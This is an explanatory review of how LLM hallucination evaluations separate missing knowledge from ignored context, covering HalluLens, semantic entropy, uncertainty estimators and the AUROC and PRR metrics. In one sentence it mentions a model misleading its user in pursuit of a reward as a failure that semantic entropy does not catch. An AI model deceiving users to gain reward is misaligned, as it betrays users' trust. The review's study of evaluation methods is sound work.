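# Hallucination evaluations: telling missing knowledge from ignored context

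## Two different errors called hallucination

People say that a large language model hallucinates when its output reads well but is false or isn't supported by the material it had to work from. The word covers errors with different causes. Sometimes the model doesn't know the fact, and sometimes the fact is in the text it was given but the model answers with something else. An evaluation that reports a single hallucination rate combines these errors, so a team trying to lower the rate can't tell which one to fix.

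Suppose Firm A, a large, well-known retailer, for years gave customers 30 days to claim a refund but has since cut the period to 14 days. A customer asks Firm A's online assistant, which runs on a language model, how long the refund period is. The software gives the model the question and the firm's current policy, which states the 14-day period, but the model answers 30 days. A customer then asks the same model about the refund period at Firm B, a small company that hardly anyone has written about. This time the model isn't given a policy, and it guesses 21 days when the real period is 10.

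A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from training alone. The name comes from the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The context is the text the model receives with a question: documents, search results, output from software tools, and earlier turns of the conversation. Firm A's assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and places them in the context before the model answers. The question about Firm B was closed-book, with no documents supplied, so the model could use only its parametric knowledge.

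The answer about Firm B is a missing-knowledge error, which is a wrong answer given because the model cannot produce the fact from training and the context does not supply it. The answer about Firm A is an ignored-context error, which is an answer that conflicts with, or fails to use, sufficient context. Context is sufficient if a careful reader could answer the question correctly from it, and an evaluator has to check this first. If the supplied policy had dealt only with damaged goods, the model would not have been at fault for ignoring it.

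### Faithfulness and factuality

An answer is faithful if the context supports it, whether or not it is true. It is factual if it is true of the world, whatever the context contains. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) made this distinction in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* because some earlier researchers had treated the source text as the "fact", which makes faithfulness and factuality mean the same thing.

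The reply of 30 days at Firm A is both false and unfaithful to the document. But suppose Firm A went back to 30 days last week and nobody has updated the assistant's file. Then "30 days" is true but unfaithful, and "14 days" is faithful but false. A grader who checks answers against the world will reward a model for ignoring its document, while one who checks them against the document will reward a model for repeating an outdated document.

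In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) describe a similar case, in which the context says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers with the true year, 1998. They use it to argue for dropping the pair of terms, saying that this framing automatically counts any factually correct output as faithful. The definitions in Ji and colleagues' survey do not imply this, but the objection does apply to evaluations that score only factual correctness and report the result as faithfulness.

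Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every evaluation already includes a choice of which check decides whether an output is a hallucination, though the choice is usually unstated. Their example is a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call that a hallucination, and one who works on open questions would not. Under their definition, an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to a stated reference for truth and a stated rule for which source wins when sources conflict. A claim that the reference cannot settle counts as unknown, not false. For the refund assistant, the rule might be that the supplied policy overrides whatever the model remembers. Without such a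 rule, "30 days" shows only that the policy and the model's memory disagree.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic

Much of the literature uses another pair of terms, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", whose meanings have changed. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark unsupported passages in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They called a passage intrinsic if it misused material from the article and extrinsic if it added material that wasn't there. Extrinsic content could be true. For example, one summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gave the year. But over 90% of the extrinsic passages produced by the systems of that time were wrong.

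Ji and colleagues base the distinction on verification. Intrinsic content contradicts the source, while the source can neither support nor contradict extrinsic content. Their example of an intrinsic error is a summary that dates the approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source gives 2019. This was already a small shift from the 2020 wording, which, read literally, would classify a year that appears nowhere in the source as extrinsic, along with "30 days" given for a 14-day policy.

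*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a standard test set with scoring rules) for hallucination, changed the definitions more substantially. People now ask language models most of their questions without providing a source text, so "what the source cannot verify" no longer distinguishes hallucinations from other output. *HalluLens* therefore redefined extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the input context.

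Both usages are in circulation. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey that appeared half a year after HalluLens, keeps the source-based meaning. Hajji and colleagues use the training-data meaning and credit it to Ji and colleagues, although Ji and colleagues define the word by the source. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness types, and treats conflict between answer and context as a subtype of the faithfulness type. Readers therefore can't interpret an "extrinsic hallucination rate" without knowing which definition it uses.

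Under the training-data meaning, an answer can also be false without being a hallucination. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. By December 2024 that was false, since Paris had hosted the Games, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with what the model learned. Similarly, Firm A's customer might ask about refunds when the model has been given no policy, and be told "30 days". HalluLens would not count that answer as a hallucination either. The customer still has the wrong number, but the error is one of missing knowledge, because the model had no way to produce the current figure.

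### The three closed-book tasks of HalluLens

Hardly any developers publish their full training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) build on the benchmark in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* They accept Wikipedia as an approximation but note that it is imperfect for long answers.

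PreciseWikiQA has 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General MacArthur in April 1951. A model writes them from Wikipedia pages at ten levels of difficulty, and it writes new ones for each evaluation so that nobody can train on them. Because the answers should be in the training data, a refusal counts against the model being tested. LongWiki has 250 prompts that call for a paragraph or more. Another model splits each reply into single claims and checks them against Wikipedia passages. NonExistentRefusal consists of questions about animals, medicines, shops and products that do not exist, such as an invented Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and the tested model should decline to answer. The score is the share of replies that treat the thing as real.

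Bang and colleagues tested 13 models, the newest from 2024, so their results are now useful mainly for understanding the scoring. On PreciseWikiQA, GPT-4o refused 4% of the questions and got 45% of its attempts wrong. Llama-3.1-405B refused 57% and got 27% of its attempts wrong. Per hundred questions, GPT-4o therefore gave roughly 43 wrong answers and 53 right ones, while Llama gave roughly 12 wrong and 32 right. Llama hallucinates less, but which model a user would prefer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. When asked about nonexistent things, Llama-3.1-405B answered as if they existed 7% of the time, GPT-4o 42%, and the small Mistral-7B 86%.

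In these tasks, the word "extrinsic" covers two conditions. The MacArthur question tests recall of something the model has presumably read, while the bookstore question concerns something that no training data contains. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of recall failure. Nobody can verify from outside whether a model holds a fact, so they treat the fact as accessible if the model can be brought to answer correctly, without hints, by changing the question's wording, the instructions or the setting for how randomly the software picks words. They call an error that such a change fixes a semantic illusion. They call an error a confabulation if it persists through every variant and the model never expresses doubt.

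These labels settled after about ten paraphrases. An eleventh might still succeed, so the confabulation rate is an upper bound on what the model cannot reach. A single wrong reply about Firm B is weak evidence of missing knowledge, and ten wrong replies to ten rewordings are much better evidence. Few researchers run this check. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers, and 19 said the most important question was whether the model lacks the fact or has it and uses it wrongly. Yet in their audit of 91 papers at five major venues, most of the papers that concluded a model needed outside knowledge had never tested a different phrasing, instruction or setting.

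### When the document lacks the answer

A missing-knowledge error can resemble ignored context when the model is given an irrelevant document. Suppose the software does fetch a document about Firm B, but the document covers delivery times and does not mention refunds, and the model still answers 21 days. The model has failed to detect that the document does not answer the question, but it has not ignored an answer in its context. This is a missing-knowledge error because the refund period was not in the context and the model could not recall it. If the model had happened to recall the right period, its answer would have been true but unsupported by the document, which matters if the operator told it to use only the documents.

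The delivery page fits HalluLens's definitions of both extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination. Bang and colleagues define extrinsic content as content that the input can neither support nor refute, but their account of intrinsic hallucination includes content that the input does not support. In practice, they classify such cases as intrinsic. Their tests for intrinsic hallucination are existing ones, including FaithEval, a set of question-answering passages in which some contexts lack the answer, some contradict themselves, and some are counterfactual, with a statement that goes against common knowledge. Hajji and colleagues also use both passages without an answer and counterfactual passages to test for intrinsic hallucination.

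| Case | Ji and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, 14-day policy supplied, model answers 30 | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Ignored context |
| Firm A, nothing supplied, model gives the old 30 | No source to check | Not a hallucination | Missing knowledge |
| Firm B, nothing supplied, model guesses 21 | No source to check | Extrinsic | Missing knowledge |
| Firm B, delivery page supplied, model guesses 21 | Extrinsic | Fits both; filed as intrinsic | Missing knowledge |

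Grouping the two errors does harm because they call for different behaviour. Given the delivery page, the model should abstain (decline to answer or say that it does not know), but given Firm A's policy, it should answer 14 days. A model that always abstains would score perfectly on passages that lack the answer and zero on counterfactual ones, and averaging the scores would make it look middling at both.

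### Two senses of calibration

"Calibration" most often means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 90% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 90% confidence are correct.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. That phenomenon, the construct, is a quantity nobody can measure directly, such as mathematical skill. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the ideal as an indicator perfectly calibrated to its construct. Evaluators can partly check this for tests of ignored context. Across a range of models, scores on two such tests should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either correlates with scores on a trivia quiz. If the quiz predicts the context scores just as well, the tests have probably measured general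 ability rather than a specific tendency to ignore context.

A model's confidence can match its accuracy even when its accuracy is a poor measure of how well it follows the documents it is given. For example, a model might answer 1,000 refund questions with 90% confidence in each answer. In 900 of them, the supplied policy agrees with the model's memory, and the model gets 855 right. In the other 100, the policy contradicts its memory, and it gets 45 right. Its overall accuracy is 90%, exactly matching its confidence. Anyone who reads that 90% as a measure of how well the model follows its documents will miss that it got 55 of the 100 questions wrong where following them made a difference.

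### Different remedies

Keeping the errors apart matters in practice because they call for different repairs. For missing knowledge, Bang and colleagues name two: abstention, which prevents the invented answer but adds no knowledge, and retrieval, which can supply the fact. In Firm B's case, the model can read the 10 days from the policy if it is retrieved, and otherwise "I don't know" is a better reply than 21. Bang and colleagues argue for these remedies but do not measure how well they work. Kim and colleagues' results are a reason not to expect too much, since confabulations were the hardest errors to correct even when the model received outside knowledge.

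At Firm A, retrieval has already put the right figure, 14 days, in the context. Retrieving more documents might help if they repeat that figure prominently, but a wider search could just as well bring in an old help page that still gives 30.

Abstention has a different problem, because software that makes a model decline to answer needs some sign of doubt to act on. One such sign is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers vary after grouping those with the same meaning. A model asked about Firm B ten times may well give different guesses. But if it answers "30 days" all ten times about Firm A, the semantic entropy is zero and the software lets the wrong answer through to the customer.

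## What uncertainty estimates measure and which knowledge errors they catch

Semantic entropy is one of many uncertainty estimates, scores meant to show how unsure a model is of an answer. Software can compute them without the right answer, so operators use them to decide which replies to block or pass to a human. Each score measures some property of the model, such as how widely it spreads probability over possible replies, and not whether the answer is correct, so an evaluator has to test whether that property correlates with error.

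Agnimo and colleagues sorted 46 estimators by the access to the model they require. White-box estimators need the model's probabilities or internal states, while black-box estimators need only its text. A commercial service may provide only text, which rules out white-box estimators.

### Token probability and predictive entropy

A language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Suppose the model answers "21 days" about Firm B, with a probability of 0.4 for "21" and 0.95 for "days". The whole answer then has a probability of 0.38. The negative natural logarithm of this probability, here 0.97, is one of the simplest uncertainty estimates. Agnimo and colleagues call it maximum sequence probability and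 recommend it as a baseline that takes little compute.

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers get low probabilities. Many researchers therefore average the tokens' log probabilities instead. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but admit that it has little theoretical justification.

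Predictive entropy takes in all the answers the model might have given. If P(y) is the probability of answer y, then

H = −Σ P(y) ln P(y)

Entropy is a sum over every possible answer. It is low when one answer has nearly all the probability and high when many answers are about equally likely. Nobody can list every possible answer, so software estimates entropy from a sample.

This measure treats different wordings of the same answer as different outcomes. A model that is sure the period is 21 days will look uncertain if it varies its phrasing between "21 days", "three weeks" and "You have 21 days".

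### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and others introduced in 2023, counts meanings instead. In Farquhar and colleagues' version, the software first asks the model the same question ten times, with the randomness setting high enough for the answers to differ. Another model then compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Finally, the software computes the entropy over the groups:

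SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning group c. The standard version computes p(c) from token probabilities. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of sampled answers that fall in the group, so it needs only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

Suppose ten answers about Firm B are 21 days four times, 30 days three times, 14 days twice and 28 days once. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their terms in the sum are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23. The semantic entropy is therefore about 1.28 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give 2.30, the maximum for this sample size. Ten identical answers would form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy would be 0 because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

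Papers differ on the formula, so their scores aren't always comparable, and a cut-off chosen for one version isn't valid for another. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) prints a version that averages the logarithms over the groups without weighting them by probability. Applied to the shares above, it gives 1.51 instead of 1.28. For a nine-to-one split it gives 1.20, where the weighted sum gives 0.33, because one stray answer counts as much as the other nine together. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores single claims by sorting 25 sampled replies into those that support the claim, contradict it or do neither. With at most three groups, that score can't exceed 1.10.

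The software can also group answers incorrectly. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The software put these in separate groups and flagged the model as uncertain, although the answers agreed. An evaluator testing refund periods would want to confirm that it puts "21 days" and "three weeks" in the same group.

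Sampling ten answers and comparing them takes much more compute than generating one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) offers a statistical method for estimating the same quantity with less compute. Another shortcut is to estimate it from the model's internal states.

### Self-ratings, stated confidence and probes

The P(True) estimator has the model rate its own answer. The software samples several answers, shows them to the model along with the model's most probable answer, and asks whether that answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True", not the word it prints. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, the prompt also included up to 20 solved examples.

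Stated confidence is simpler still. The prompt asks the model for an answer and a confidence percentage, and the software uses that percentage as given. This works with any model, but Kim and colleagues found that models from several families consistently gave high percentages with wrong answers. When a model declined to answer, the percentage was nearly always close to zero, so it added little information beyond the refusal.

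*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) tested four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 200 questions, half of which had no answer because they concerned invented people, fictional diseases or future events. The models' stated confidence ranked correct responses above incorrect ones in only 28% to 36% of pairs, worse than the 50% expected by chance. The entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over a reply, ranked about 76% of pairs correctly, but it failed on citations, where made-up references had lower entropy than real ones. The question set is small and half of it was designed to provoke invention, so the results may not carry over to ordinary questions.

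A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text, and predicts whether the answer is wrong. It takes little compute to run, but it must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, probes did worse on questions unlike their training questions. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids the marking by training probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. On Llama-2-7B, these probes beat probes trained on correctness, though methods using ten times as much compute did better. Such a probe probably misses the same errors that semantic entropy misses. If ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, the probe learns to predict zero for them.

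### How to tell whether an estimate works

The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, two errors might have semantic entropies of 1.28 and 0, and three correct answers 0.69, 0.33 and 0. The first error scores higher than all three correct answers, while the second scores lower than two and ties with one. Counting a tie as half, the AUROC is 3.5 out of 6 pairs, or 0.58.

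When a test mixes kinds of error, a high overall AUROC can hide poor performance on one of them. If each kind is compared with the same correct answers, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each is. Suppose an uncertainty estimate has an AUROC of 0.90 on 80 missing-knowledge errors and 0.40 on 20 ignored-context errors. Its overall AUROC is 0.80, even though it does worse than chance on the ignored-context errors.

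An operator who plans to block uncertain answers may care more about the prediction-rejection ratio. Agnimo and colleagues compute it by rejecting answers from the most to the least uncertain and tracking the average quality of those that remain. They compare the area under that curve with the areas for random rejection and for an oracle that rejects the worst answers first:

PRR = (area for the estimate − area for random) ÷ (area for the oracle − area for random)

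For a model that gets 60% of its answers right, random rejection has an area of 0.60 and the oracle about 0.91. An estimate with an area of 0.75 therefore has a ratio of about 0.49, which means it achieves roughly half the possible improvement over random rejection. A negative ratio means the estimate does worse than random rejection.

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The common version puts answers with similar confidence into bins, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 65% are right. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the calibration error is 8 points.

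A confidence score can have a low calibration error and still fail to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the score never varies. Calibration error also can't be computed directly from entropy, which isn't a probability and so can't be compared with accuracy. Agnimo and colleagues instead use a rank-calibration error, which checks whether answers with higher uncertainty tend to be of lower quality.

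### Why missing knowledge spreads answers out

If a fact appears often in the training text, a model usually puts most of its probability on one meaning, and repeated samples agree. The training text contained hardly anything about Firm B but plenty about refund periods in general, so the model spreads its probability over several plausible periods, and which one it gives depends on chance.

Farquhar and colleagues based their claim about semantic entropy on this pattern. They define a confabulation as an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts the random choices) can change it. When they asked Llama 2 Chat 70B what the protein STARD10 does, it variously answered that the protein regulates cell growth signals, the cell's skeleton, or the exchange of genes in cell division. The protein actually transports lipids.

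Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and school mathematics. The averages were 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary predictive entropy and 0.687 for a probe. In a further test on 150 factual claims from short biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 little-known people, the discrete version of semantic entropy also beat P(True) and directly asking whether each claim was likely to be true.

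Every question in the five sets was closed-book. One set, SQuAD, normally comes with passages that contain the answers, but Farquhar and colleagues left them out because models given the passages made too few errors to study. Their results are therefore evidence about failures of recall, not about ignored documents. More recently, Agnimo and colleagues ran their estimators on PreciseWikiQA, the closed-book questions from HalluLens. Every family of estimators detected errors better than chance, and the token-probability and white-box sampling families did best. The estimators were much worse at detecting errors about a supplied document.

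Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address answers that are consistently wrong because the training data were wrong, systematic failures of reasoning, or a model that misleads its user in pursuit of a reward. In a University of Oxford (2024) press release, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Their tests still counted such mistakes as errors, so they treat 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

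They also attribute the errors it catches to a lack of knowledge. Their experiments don't establish this, because they checked whether answers were wrong but not whether the model lacked the fact. In one of their own examples, a model names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others, so it can evidently produce the fact some of the time.

A model can also lack knowledge and still answer consistently, because missing knowledge spreads answers out only if several answers seem plausible. If nearly every shop offered 30 days, a model that knew nothing about Firm B might answer "30 days" ten times out of ten. The entropy would be zero, even though missing knowledge caused the error.

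### Persistent errors without a document

Kim and colleagues measured how often detectors miss persistent closed-book errors. They ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They classified each wrong answer by asking the model different variants of the question, but gave the methods under test only the original.

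They did this classification twice, first with instructions that asked only for a short answer, then with an added instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The miss rates below are averages for the seven detectors that rely on uncertainty.

| Kind of wrong answer | Share, no invitation | Share, with invitation | Missed, no invitation | Missed, with invitation |
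|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion: some variant gets the right answer | 62% | 64% | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Confabulation: wrong every time, no doubt expressed | 36% | 4% | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Expressed uncertainty: never right, doubt expressed at least once | 2% | 32% | 22.9% | 30.8% |

When the model wasn't invited to say it didn't know, the detectors missed about as many confabulations as semantic illusions, so an error that survives rewording isn't necessarily harder to detect. When it was invited to, the model expressed uncertainty in most of the confabulations. The detectors missed half of the few it still asserted.

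The 50.4% is an average over very different detectors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points, and it applies to only 4% of the wrong answers. If the shares and the miss rates describe the same set of errors, the detectors would miss about 2 confabulations and about 23 semantic illusions in every 100 wrong answers. Detectors are most likely to miss a stubborn error once the model has had the chance to admit doubt, but most of the errors they miss are on questions the model could have answered correctly if asked differently.

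Which signal works also depends on the kind of error. Detectors that use the model's expressions of doubt were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations, which contain no such expressions. Detectors that use internal states found confabulations more often than any other uncertainty-based group. The study covers two fairly small models, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

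Kim and colleagues' "confabulation" is not Farquhar and colleagues'. Farquhar and colleagues require the answer to change arbitrarily between samples, while Kim and colleagues require it to stay wrong, whether or not it changes. If the model expresses no doubt anywhere, the two definitions apply to Firm B, whose real period is 10 days, as follows:

| Answers about Firm B | Semantic entropy of ten samples | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
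|---|---|---|---|
| Four different wrong periods, split 4-3-2-1, and never 10 days under any rewording | 1.28 | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| 21 days five times, 10 days five times | 0.69 | The wrong answers are confabulations | Semantic illusion, if the original answer was wrong |
| 21 days every time, under every rewording | 0 | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

A claim that some method "detects confabulations" can therefore be true under one definition and false under the other.

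### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Simhi and colleagues separate knowledge from certainty and give each combination a name:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the fact | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the fact | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The scattered answers about Firm B are informed hedging in this scheme, and ten identical wrong guesses would be an uninformed guess.

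The researchers tested each model's knowledge by asking every closed-book question six times. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as missing if all six were wrong. Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B got all six right on about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and about a third of those in Natural Questions, a set drawn from Google searches. Under 6% of questions got a mix of right and wrong answers.

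They then asked the models the known questions again with different surrounding text, such as a request to be accurate or the hesitant phrasing of a shy user. The models got roughly 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of the known Natural Questions. For example, Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

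To check the labels, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which shifts a model's internal states towards those typical of correct answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only where the model already has the fact. It corrected about 13% to 21% of errors on known facts and about 5% to 7% of errors on missing facts. This difference supports the labels, although steering left most errors on known facts uncorrected.

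The study measured certainty by the probability of the first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. It set each measure's cut-off where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts were still classed as high-certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The same confident errors tended to recur when the prompt changed, which suggests that they weren't only a result of imperfect cut-offs. For Mistral on Natural Questions, measured by first-token probability, the sets of confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by 41% on average, against 14% for random sets of errors of the same size.

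Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make the problem of confident errors worse. About a fifth of the basic Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. When Simhi and colleagues used uncertainty to decide when a model should abstain, it worked well for errors in general but much worse for confident errors about known facts. Probes of the model's internal states did better on those errors.

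Such errors are neither missing-knowledge nor ignored-context errors, because the model can produce the fact and had no document to ignore. An evaluator therefore can't treat every closed-book error as missing knowledge, and how many to exclude depends on the test for knowledge. Simhi and colleagues require six right answers out of six. Kim and colleagues accept a single right answer from any variant, and for the typical semantic illusion fewer than one variant in five succeeded. If a model guesses refund periods at random, it will eventually say 10 days for Firm B, and because of that one lucky guess its confabulation would be classified as a semantic illusion.

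### Confident refusals

Suppose we ask the model about Firm B's refund policy ten times, and each time it replies that it has no information. All ten replies mean the same thing, so the semantic entropy is zero, as it is when the model answers "30 days" ten times about Firm A. Token probabilities can mislead in the same way, because a refusal is often a stock phrase that the model produces with high probability. Both scores show that the model has settled on a reply, even though that reply is that it doesn't know the policy.

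Refusals can therefore distort an AUROC. Counting them as errors lowers it, because they have low uncertainty, while counting them as correct raises it. Agnimo and colleagues removed refusals from PreciseWikiQA before computing the scores. In NonExistentRefusal, which asks about invented things, they counted refusals as correct. Their rankings of estimators transferred less well between models on NonExistentRefusal, where the average rank correlation was 0.30, than on PreciseWikiQA, where it was 0.66.

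Kim and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, since their uncertainty-based detectors gave expressed uncertainty the highest average score of any kind of wrong answer. One reason is that some of those detectors use the model's own expressions of doubt. Another is that the label applies to a whole question, which counts as expressed uncertainty if the model voices doubt under any variant and is never right. The reply that a detector scored may therefore have been an ordinary wrong guess. Evaluators who rely on semantic entropy or token probability are safer separating out the refusals first and computing the scores on the remaining answers.

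## Whether uncertainty estimates reveal ignored context

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions without a document. Once there is a document in the context, a model can also go wrong by ignoring it, and a short argument suggests that the usual uncertainty estimates can miss this error:

1. Token probability, predictive entropy and semantic entropy describe how concentrated the model's answers are, given the question and the document.
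2. None of them compares the answer with the document.
3. A strong memory can concentrate the answers on a fact that the document contradicts.
4. A model can therefore ignore its document and still have low uncertainty.

The document affects these scores only by changing the probabilities of the answers. Suppose two models read Firm A's policy, and one gives "14 days" a probability of 0.97 while the other gives "30 days" a probability of 0.97. If they spread the remaining 0.03 in the same way, they have the same entropy, because entropy depends on the sizes of the probabilities and not on which answers they belong to.

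The argument doesn't apply to some estimates. P(True) has the model estimate the probability that its own answer is true, and if the prompt also includes the policy, the model could detect that the answer doesn't match it. Other estimates use the model's internal states, which may reflect how it processed the document. The argument also shows only that a model can ignore a document and still have low uncertainty, not how often this happens.

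Whether an uncertainty estimate detects the error depends on how strongly the model has memorized an answer. In this table, the model has memorized a 30-day policy for Firm A and no policy for Firm B. The context contains each firm's current policy, which is 14 days for Firm A and 10 days for Firm B.

| | Document used | Document ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Strong memory (Firm A) | "14 days" ten times. Right, semantic entropy 0 | "30 days" ten times. Wrong, semantic entropy 0 |
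| Weak memory (Firm B) | "10 days" ten times. Right, semantic entropy 0 | Four wrong periods, split 4-3-2-1. Wrong, semantic entropy 1.28 |

Semantic entropy detects the ignored document at Firm B, where the model has no other source for the answer, but not at Firm A. Its AUROC on ignored-context errors therefore depends on which facts the test covers. If the errors are split evenly between the two types, the AUROC is 0.75, because the Firm B errors have higher entropy than every correct answer and the Firm A errors have the same entropy as the correct answers. The AUROC rises to 0.95 if 90% of the errors are like the one at Firm B, and falls to 0.55 if only 10% are. A test about obscure facts could make semantic entropy look excellent at detecting ignored documents, even if the method missed nearly every such error about well-known facts.

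### Whether a contradicting document raises uncertainty

The table treats a document as either used or ignored, but a policy that contradicts the model's memory might change only some of the answers. If the model answers "30 days" seven times and "14 days" three times, the semantic entropy is 0.61, so the operator does get a warning.

This objection is partly right, but the entropy is also 0.61 if the model answers "14 days" seven times and "30 days" three times. The score can indicate that memory and document disagree, but not which one the model followed, so an operator who blocks every answer with an entropy above 0.5 would block correct 14-day replies along with wrong 30-day ones. The entropy also falls as memory gets stronger, to 0.33 when nine of ten answers are "30 days" and to 0 when all ten are.

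How much a contradicting document raises uncertainty in practice is an empirical question, which Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, set out to answer. They ask a model the same question with and without a document and state five axioms for how its uncertainty should change:

| Axiom | Answer with the document | Relation to the document | Uncertainty should |
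|---|---|---|---|
| Positively consistent | Unchanged | Document supports it | Fall |
| Negatively consistent | Unchanged | Document contradicts it | Rise |
| Positively changed | Changed | Document contradicts the old answer and supports the new one | Fall |
| Negatively changed | Changed | Document supports the old answer and contradicts the new one | Rise |
| Neutrally consistent | Unchanged | Document is unrelated | Stay about the same |

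The axioms assume that the document is true and doesn't contradict itself. Soudani and colleagues derive the two axioms for changed answers from the principle that wrong answers should have higher uncertainty than right ones. They justify the other three by intuition.

A case is negatively consistent when the answers with and without the document have the same meaning and a person reading the document could infer that this answer is wrong. Firm A fits this definition because the model answers 30 days both with and without the policy, although the policy specifies 14.

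The match with ignored context isn't exact. A document that rules out 30 days without giving the right period contradicts the answer but isn't sufficient context. Some ignored-context errors also fall under other axioms or none. If a model says 14 days without the policy but 30 after reading the 14-day policy, its answer is negatively changed, but it still contradicts sufficient context. If the model says 30 days without the policy and 21 with it, no axiom applies, a gap Soudani and colleagues acknowledge.

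Researchers tested seven uncertainty estimators on Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B, using 3,000 short factual questions from each of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. Some documents came from ordinary search software, and the researchers chose others as relevant or irrelevant.

On PopQA, adding a document lowered average uncertainty, even when the document was irrelevant. Mistral's semantic entropy fell from 5.66 to 3.73 with an irrelevant document and to 3.26 with a relevant one. These values are high because the researchers use the unweighted version of the formula. Another estimator, EigV, is roughly a count of distinct meanings and equals 1 when all the answers agree. For Mistral, it fell from 4.18 to 1.08 with either kind of document. The irrelevant document made Mistral's answers nearly unanimous without making them more accurate, though some of that agreement may have come from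 repeated refusals.

For ignored context, the closest test is the one with relevant documents. These are the average scores for Llama 2 on PopQA, without and then with the document:

| Estimator | Unchanged right answers | Unchanged wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 1.24 → 0.34 | 1.08 → 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 4.68 → 3.11 | 4.39 → 4.11 |
| EigV | 4.07 → 1.08 | 2.76 → 1.91 |

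The axiom requires uncertainty to rise for the unchanged wrong answers. All seven estimators gave lower values, although none of the decreases was statistically significant. The data therefore give no sign that the contradicting document raised uncertainty, but they don't establish that uncertainty fell.

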